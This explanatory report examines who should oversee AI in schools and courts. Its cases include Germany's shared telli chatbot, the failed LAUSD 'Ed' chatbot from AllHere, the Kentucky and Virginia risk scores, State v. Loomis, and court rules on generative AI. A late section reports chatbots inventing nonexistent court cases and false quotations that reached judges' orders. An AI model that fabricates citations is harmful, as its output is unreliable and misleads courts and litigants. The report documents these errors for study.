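All 16 German Länder together commissioned a chatbot for schools from FWU, the media institute they jointly own. heise online's *Chatbot for schools* describes the tool, originally called telli, as a layer between schools and several language models, including ones from OpenAI and Meta. Teachers can upload documents and share a learning task with pupils through a QR code. Because the layer is separate from the models, the Länder can replace a model without retraining every teacher on a new product.

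Each Land still decided when to introduce the chatbot. Bremen went first. Schleswig-Holstein, Saarland, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia followed in late 2025, according to FWU's *telli an weiteren Schulen im Einsatz* (2025). Lower Saxony tested it with 30 schools and four teacher-training seminars before releasing it to all public schools in February 2026 (heise online's *Telli*). FWU's *Thüringen bringt KI-Chatbot telli an seine Schulen* (2026) announced the chatbot's introduction in Thuringia that April.

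Joint buying has not stopped the Länder from running their own checks or offering other tools. Bavaria added AI functions to its own school learning platform the same month it introduced telli, and it said both had passed a thorough legal and technical review (Bayerisches Kultusministerium's *KI für alle* (2025)). If all 16 Länder repeat that review in full, they lose part of the saving from buying together.

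Legal responsibility also stays with each Land. Berlin's government told the city-state's parliament that the education ministry is the deployer under the EU's AI Act and that FWU runs the chatbot on the ministry's behalf. Schools therefore don't have to act as deployers, which few of them could do.

A minor problem with the chatbot's name showed how shared projects can make it unclear who is responsible. In May 2026 FWU renamed the chatbot AIS.chat. A member of the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, asked which Bavarian office had checked the trademark before the launch and what the change would cost schools. The ministry answered that naming the chatbot was part of the project that all 16 Länder had given to FWU. A parliament would have the same difficulty finding out who had checked the chatbot for a more serious fault.

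The German federal government mostly contributes money. In May 2026 its education ministry invited applications for research on teaching with data and AI, under a joint initiative with the Länder (BMBFSFJ's *Förderaufruf Bund-Länder-Initiative Digitales Lehren und Lernen* (2026)). Funding research is a sensible task for the federal government, since each Land might otherwise rely on the others to pay for it.

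### American guidance and the districts that apply it

In the United States, more than 13,000 local districts make most decisions about school software. Federal law bars the Department of Education from controlling the curriculum. In July 2025 the department told districts that they may spend federal grants on AI if they meet the grants' existing conditions, but it does not test products for them.

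By the end of 2025, more than 30 states had published guidance on AI in schools. Most of it is advice that districts may ignore, but Tennessee and Ohio require districts to adopt an AI policy. Ohio set a deadline of July 2026 and wrote a model policy that districts could use. However, a district can comply with such a law by adopting a policy that nobody follows, and the law does not establish whether a particular AI essay grader works.

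Poorer districts have had less help with AI. In surveys by the research organisation RAND in autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers to use AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. The gap may have narrowed since then, and training is only a rough sign of whether a district can judge a product. Still, a poor district can copy a state's model policy for free, but it has to pay for an engineer who can examine a company's software.

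### Los Angeles and the chatbot called Ed

A district's size does not guarantee good judgement either. The Los Angeles Unified School District is the second largest in the country and has its own lawyers and inspector general. In June 2023 its board approved a $6.2 million contract with AllHere, a small company in Boston, for a chatbot to answer families' questions about grades, attendance and school transport. *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) describes the company as having little or no experience with AI.

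Superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched the chatbot, Ed, on 20 March 2024 and said it would be available immediately to 55,000 pupils. Within three months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and its chief executive had left. The district switched Ed off because AllHere had nobody left to supervise it, according to LA School Report. The district had already paid about $3 million.

A former AllHere engineer, Chris Whiteley, then alleged that the company had mishandled pupils' data. According to *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024), Whiteley said that Ed included personal information in every request to a language model, even when it wasn't needed to answer the question. If a mother of ten had asked about one child's timetable, Ed would have processed data about all ten. Whiteley also said that seven out of eight requests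 went to servers abroad, and he showed the journalists source code to support this.

The contract seems to have prohibited much of this. Carvalho told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that it contained specific language against some of the alleged shortcuts. A district spokesperson told LAist that the company could not store pupils' data outside the country without permission. But a ban on storing data abroad may not stop a company from processing it there, and no one can tell from a contract what the software actually does.

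Whiteley said he had warned the district, its inspector general and state education officials before he went to the press, and had received no reply. If his account is right, the state had a chance to look into the problem but no clear duty to do so.

AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million, and she pleaded not guilty. Carvalho had promised that, within about three months, a task force would examine what went wrong. Keierleber and Moore found no published findings 19 months later, and the inspector general's reports for 2024 and 2025 did not mention AllHere.

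In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and the district put him on paid leave. He resigned on 21 June. He has denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reported on his resignation.

An outside reviewer might have asked for AllHere's accounts and traced where its chatbot, Ed, sent data. The reviewer might still have missed the problems, since prosecutors say the company deceived even investors, who had their own money at risk. But the reviewer would have had no stake in the product's success. The Los Angeles school district stood to gain from recommending Ed, because its contract promised it a 2% royalty if other districts used the chatbot.

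Another district's purchase was little help as a reference. In October 2022, Miami-Dade, which Carvalho had led until early that year, gave AllHere a $1.89 million contract for a text-messaging service. In November 2024, after AllHere had abandoned the work, Miami-Dade moved to bar the company for three years. Neither district would have learned much from the other's contract unless one of them had tested the product.

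### One privacy agreement for many districts

American districts do share some of the work of vetting software. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a nonprofit network of state alliances, publishes a standard contract called the National Data Privacy Agreement. It works as follows:

1. A district and a provider sign the agreement and list the data that the product will collect. The provider promises, among other things, not to sell pupils' data and to report breaches.
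2. The provider can also sign a "general offer" that extends the same privacy terms to other districts in the state.
3. Another district accepts the offer by adding its own signature. It still negotiates the price and the service for itself.

Thousands of districts in more than half the states take part, and they can look up each other's agreements in a public registry. If 400 districts in a state each used the same 50 products, separate contracts would require 20,000 negotiations. General offers would reduce that to 50, and the other 19,950 contracts would each need only a signature.

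The agreement also gives a small district the kind of privacy terms that many Canadian school boards lacked when PowerSchool was breached. However, signing it does not require anyone to test whether the software meets those terms or how well it works. A district that mistakes a signed agreement for an audit could repeat Los Angeles's error.

Australia comes closer to a shared product check. Education Services Australia, a company that the country's education ministers jointly own, runs a common assessment of the security and privacy of school software. Each school system can reuse the findings and still refuse a product. Ministers also agreed to give the company $1 million to set out what they expect of generative AI products, according to EducationHQ's *Education ministers approve framework for AI in schools*.

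### What a school knows and what it cannot test

The case for local control is strongest for decisions about how a class uses AI. A teacher knows what pupils have already covered and who is still learning the language of instruction. Testing an AI tutor in English would not show how well it works in a Welsh-medium school. Parents can also influence a local board more easily than a national ministry. In April 2026, the Los Angeles school board responded to parents' concerns by voting for limits on classroom screen time in each grade.

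Parental consent needs both levels. A national or state law can give parents the right to refuse an AI tutor, but only the school can provide another way to do the same lesson. Without an alternative, the right is of little use, because refusing would leave the child with nothing to do.

Research on learning supports a stronger central role in testing products. In an experiment published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version of it, or their usual materials. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Pupils with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and not significantly worse in the exam.

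A school that looked only at homework marks would have concluded that both chatbots helped. Detecting the harm required a comparison group and an exam without AI, which a region or national body can organise far more easily than a school. But the tutoring version relied on teachers to supply solutions, hints and common mistakes for each problem. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the exact effects may have changed, but pupils still need to be tested without the tool.

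For most school software, the best arrangement is a shared product test, with regions and schools choosing the tools and deciding how to use them in lessons. The body that runs the test should be large enough to employ engineers and demand access to the product. An American state or the German Länder acting together could do this as well as a national agency. The testing body should not earn money from the products it approves, and it should publish its results so that small districts can use them without hiring their own experts.

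Grades that decide university places need more central control than lesson tools do, because pupils from different schools compete for the same places. Common rules can keep grades comparable, but someone who has seen a pupil's work must be able to correct that pupil's result. In 2020 England initially let schools appeal if they had sent in the wrong data, but pupils could not appeal against their teachers' ranking. In Ofqual's example, the pupil ranked 18th would have had no way to show that the school deserved one more B.

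## Who should oversee AI in courts?

An education ministry can order its schools to stop using a grading tool, but governments have much less power over a judge who consults a risk score, because judges must be free to decide cases without outside pressure. The government is often a party to the case, as the prosecutor in criminal cases or the defendant when someone challenges a decision to stop their benefits. If a ministry could choose the software judges rely on, or read the questions they ask a chatbot, it could influence cases in which it has a stake.

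A regulator can test an AI transcription tool on recordings of mock hearings without learning anything about a judge's reasoning. The logs of a judge's AI research assistant are more sensitive, since a reviewer may learn from them which arguments the judge considered and rejected. Reviewing such logs usually falls to the judiciary, if anyone does it. The EU left supervision of judicial AI to its member states, and the OMB memoranda on AI in federal agencies do not bind the federal courts.

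The choice is often between a national judicial body, regional judiciaries, and individual courts. Even a judicial body can threaten judges' independence, especially if it has a say in whether they keep their jobs. Economists have compared what judges did before and after bail and sentencing scores were introduced, and this research shows how much these choices matter.

### Kentucky's bail score

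After an arrest, an American judge often decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has used scores to inform this decision since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) lists the 12 yes-or-no questions in the version introduced in March 2011, with the points for each. Suppose a defendant has another case pending (7 points), no verified local address (2), a past misdemeanour conviction (2) and a past failure to appear in court (2). The defendant scores 13, which counts as moderate risk. If the defendant also has no verified means of support, the score is 14, which counts as high risk.

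In June 2011 the Kentucky legislature required judges to consider each defendant's risk level and recommended no money bail for those at low or moderate risk, but it left the final decision to judges. About 90% of cases were in those two groups, but in the months before the law, judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them.

Megan Stevenson studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but far fewer people left jail than the legislature might have expected. Among defendants at low or moderate risk, the release rate rose from 63% to 67%, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). The rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Stevenson also found that more defendants missed court or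 committed crimes before trial. The effects on bail faded as judges returned to their old habits.

In July 2013 Kentucky switched to a newer score from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. A year later the foundation announced a "truly remarkable result" in *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014): crime among released defendants had fallen by close to 15%, and more people had been released. Six months was too short to support that claim, since the 2011 reform had also looked better at first than it did later.

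Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, and the method of calculating them stayed the same that summer. The recommendation was new and applied only to scores below 14. Albright compared changes in bail on either side of that cutoff and found that decisions to set no money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%. Release rose much less, probably because many of the people who benefited would have paid their bail anyway.

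Some judges may have ignored risk levels before the law required them to check, which would inflate the estimate. The 2025 version of the paper corrects for this and puts the effect at 30 to 40% for cases near the cutoff (Albright, 2025).

Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges political cover. If a released defendant commits a crime, an elected judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. An auditor who tested only how well Kentucky's score predicted missed court dates would have overlooked much of its influence. Setting the dividing line at 14 and deciding what to recommend below it are policy decisions that accuracy tests cannot settle.

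### How one recommendation widened a racial gap

Before the reform, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received no-money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to receive it. In the 2024 version, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

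Most of the racial difference came from variation between judges rather than within each judge's decisions. Judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright let the response vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had also found that the reform did not change racial gaps in detention once she accounted for differences in regional trends.

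A reform can create a statewide racial gap even when each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In an invented example, two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants. In the first county 50 are Black, in the second 300 are, and the rest are white. Both counties initially grant no-money bail to 35% of defendants of each race, so there is no gap. After the reform, the first county's judge grants it to 60% of each race and the second county's judge to 40%. Statewide, 52% of white defendants now get it, compared with 43% of Black defendants.

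A body can detect this unequal treatment only by comparing both counties' records, which is a strong reason to collect bail data for a whole state. The racial findings need some caution because the 2025 version of Albright's paper no longer has a section on them. Albright also could not establish why judges in more diverse counties responded less. The link between judges' responses and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for whether a county was rural.

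### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia's legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison to make room for violent ones. The state's sentencing commission, a body within the judicial branch, built a score from the records of 1,500 offenders, tried it in six judicial circuits and introduced a revised version statewide in July 2002. Offenders who scored below a cut-off were marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and judges followed that recommendation in 44% of cases.

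In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just below and just above the risk-score cut-off. These offenders were nearly alike apart from the recommendation, so differences in their sentences show its effect. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To measure the overall effect of risk scores, Stevenson and Doleac also compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after scoring was introduced.

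Overall, imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall. Judges were more lenient with people who had low scores but harsher with the rest, although the policy was meant only to divert people from imprisonment. Reoffending did not fall either, and the 2019 draft's main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

A separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet it shortened actual sentences for rape by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from criticism when they were lenient, which resembles Albright's explanation for Kentucky.

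Virginia's judges departed from the score partly because of offenders' age. The score rated young people as riskier because they reoffend more often, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the score raised the chance of imprisonment for offenders under 23 by 4 percentage points compared with older ones. If judges had followed the score fully, the increase would have been 15 points. Racial gaps did not detectably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the score.

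### Would a stricter rule make treatment more equal?

Kentucky's counties all had the same score, law and recommendation, but they still treat defendants very differently. The share of cases in which defendants leave jail without a money condition ranges from 5% in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*. Different mixes of cases may explain some of this range, but hardly all of it. Requiring every court in the country to use the same score would probably leave much of the variation in place.

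Requiring judges to follow the score would make results more equal in some respects. Albright calculates that if the recommendation alone had determined bail in Kentucky, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, compared with an actual gap of 9.3 points. In Virginia, strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened young people's sentences, according to the published version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac 2024). A legislature could reasonably want less imprisonment without longer sentences for young people, but strict adherence would produce both.

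Enforcing such a rule also puts pressure on judges. Virginia's legislature votes every eight years on whether to reappoint them, and since 2009 it has formally considered how often they follow the sentencing guidelines. A judge who rightly departs from a faulty score could therefore look like a poor performer. Judges must already explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. This would be a better check if an appeal court could review the explanation, but Virginia law doesn't allow this.

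Some variation between counties reflects local conditions. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia judges were more likely to divert low-risk offenders if the county offered an alternative such as mental health treatment. Ordering judges to divert offenders would be pointless in a county with no such programme, but the state could pay for one.

Local validation means checking whether a score predicts as well in a particular place as it did where its developer tested it. Most counties are too small to do this alone, just as a single council is usually too small to evaluate a benefit score. Measuring a 15% rate of missed court dates to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 545 released defendants. A state can pool data from similar counties. Virginia's commission could do this because it keeps a record of every felony sentence.

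### *State v. Loomis* and oversight by appeal

If no body checks risk scores in advance, a defendant can still challenge one on appeal. Eric Loomis did this in Wisconsin after pleading guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven in a shooting, which he denied. The judge received a presentence report on Loomis's background, along with results from COMPAS, commercial software that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis was rated high risk on all three of its scales. The presentence report warned against using risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone, but the judge cited them, among other reasons, when he ruled out probation.

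Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret, that the score compared him with a group instead of assessing him individually, and that it improperly took account of his sex. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool, at sentencing, but not to use it to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also explain what other factors support the sentence. COMPAS reports must carry warnings, including that the method is secret, that nobody had completed a study validating the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that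 some studies had raised questions about whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

The appeal produced a rule for the whole state, unlike the tribunal decisions on Robodebt, but it came slowly. Wisconsin's corrections department, part of the executive branch, had chosen COMPAS as the statewide tool in 2012, so judges received its scores for about four years before the state's highest court set limits. The court could rule only on the arguments and evidence before it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that the court did not understand COMPAS well enough, and the court had refused to let the tool's developer file a brief.

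The remedy was also weak. A judge who is warned that no local study exists still does not know how far to discount a score of eight, and the court did not order a study. It is also hard to catch a judge who relies too heavily on a score but lists other reasons. In this case the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody could prove otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used risk scores at sentencing in 2019 and observed that courts had done little to restrict the secret ones.

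### Four sets of rules for generative AI

Judges and their staff now also use general-purpose chatbots to summarise documents, research the law and draft text. Court systems divide responsibility for overseeing this use in very different ways.

| Rules | Who must do what | Who checks | What is known about compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Rule 10.430 (2025) | Each court bans generative AI or adopts a policy | Mainly each court | Most trial courts have chosen to allow it |
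| New York, interim policy (2025) | Judges and staff take training and use only approved products | The state court administration approves products | No statewide figures |
| US federal courts, interim guidance (2025) | Users verify results, and courts are encouraged to write local policies | Mainly each court and judge | No national figures |
| Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 | Courts classify and register AI systems | Courts and a national judicial council | The register shows what courts declare |

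California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, adopted a rule on generative AI in July 2025. The rule gave courts that allow generative AI until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy on confidentiality, privacy, bias, safety and security risks. Courts could use the council's model policy or adapt it, according to So (2025), in *California Judicial Council implements rule for generative artificial intelligence use in court*. The ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* explains that the rule covers court staff for any purpose but judges only outside their role in deciding cases. A separate, non-binding standard guides judges when they decide cases, and the state Supreme Court handles questions of judicial ethics.

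The strictest part of the rule therefore does not cover uses where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty. This respects judicial independence but leaves appeal as the main check on those uses. *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that most of California's 58 trial courts have decided to allow generative AI, but this does not show whether staff follow the courts' policies.

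New York made more of the decisions centrally. Its court system's interim policy of October 2025 forbids all judges and non-judicial employees to put confidential information into public chatbots and limits them to AI products on an approved list. A rural court in New York therefore doesn't have to investigate a company's data practices itself, whereas a small California court that departs from the model policy may have to. However, a judge may still fail to check what an approved product writes.

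The federal judiciary's administrative office issued guidance on AI in July 2025. It allows experimentation, warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. The guidance does not cover state courts, which hear most American criminal cases.

Brazil has the most centralized system of the four. Its National Council of Justice, which judges mostly make up, supervises the administration of almost all the country's courts, state and federal, though not the Supreme Federal Court. Resolution 615 replaced an earlier set of rules from 2020. It sorts AI systems into three groups:

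- **Excessive risk:** banned uses, including systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for a judicial decision, and systems that allow no human review.
- **High risk:** uses such as evaluating evidence or reaching conclusions on how the law applies to a set of facts. Courts must assess the effects of these systems, monitor them continuously and audit them regularly.
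- **Low risk:** tasks such as transcription, sorting documents and drafting text that a judge then reviews.

Courts register their systems on Sinapses, a national platform where they can also share models. Sharing helps one court avoid building what another already has. In a 2023 survey, the council counted 140 AI projects in 62 courts, so there was plenty to share. A national committee that includes people from outside the judiciary helps keep the risk classes up to date.

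The ban appears to rule out using a score like COMPAS to justify a sentence anywhere in Brazil, so a defendant like Loomis would not need to spend years on an appeal. It also prevents any Brazilian state from testing whether a better score could reduce needless detention, so the country loses some of the benefit of letting states experiment. A register includes only what courts report. Judges whose court offers no chatbot may, under certain conditions, use one through a private subscription, and the council will find that use much harder to monitor than a system a court built.

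### Invented cases in court orders

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. By November 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected more than 500 decisions from courts worldwide that dealt with such citations. Lawyers and people representing themselves were responsible for nearly all of the false citations. The collection includes only cases that somebody noticed and a court wrote about, so it cannot show how often these errors occur.

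Judges have also issued rulings containing errors from AI tools. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders that contained errors such as false quotations. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and that the drafts had been issued before the usual checks. Brazil's National Council of Justice opened an inquiry in 2023 into a federal judge whose ruling cited nonexistent precedents generated by ChatGPT.

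Lawyers for the parties spotted the errors in both American orders. A defendant without a lawyer would have been less likely to spot them. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, a Georgia trial judge signed an order drafted by a lawyer that relied on two nonexistent decisions. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500, but only because the wife appealed.

A false citation is easy to prove once somebody looks for it. A court administration could run every draft order through software that confirms each cited case exists, without reading the judge's notes or questioning the outcome. The check would be the same in every court, so a state or national judiciary could provide it for all of them. A person would still have to read the cited cases to find any that a chatbot had misdescribed.

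### Equal treatment and independent judges

Defendants have a strong claim to equal treatment, because a judge can take away their liberty and they cannot choose their court. That claim favours having a common body test AI scores and collect results. In the United States, each state's judiciary is best suited to this work. It has enough cases to validate a score, it already makes rules for lower courts, and no national judicial body has authority over state courts. In a country such as Brazil, where the constitution gives a judicial council nationwide authority, that council can do the work.

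The common body should publish how often each court departs from recommendations and what happens to defendants afterwards. Such figures would have shown Kentucky's racial gap within a year or two. Publishing figures for individual judges is riskier, particularly if they face election. If one released defendant commits a serious crime, it could end the judge's career and frighten other judges into setting bail for everyone. A judiciary could give judges their own figures privately, along with those of colleagues who hear similar cases.

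Judges should still be free to depart from a score in any individual case, as long as they give reasons an appeal court can review. Defendants also need to know what went into the score. If Kentucky's tool rated a defendant 14 because an officer could not verify a source of income, the defendant could correct that answer and drop to moderate risk. Loomis had no way to learn how COMPAS weighed each answer. A state judiciary could require providers to disclose those weights before any of its courts use the score, and a provider would find it much harder to refuse a whole state than one defendant.
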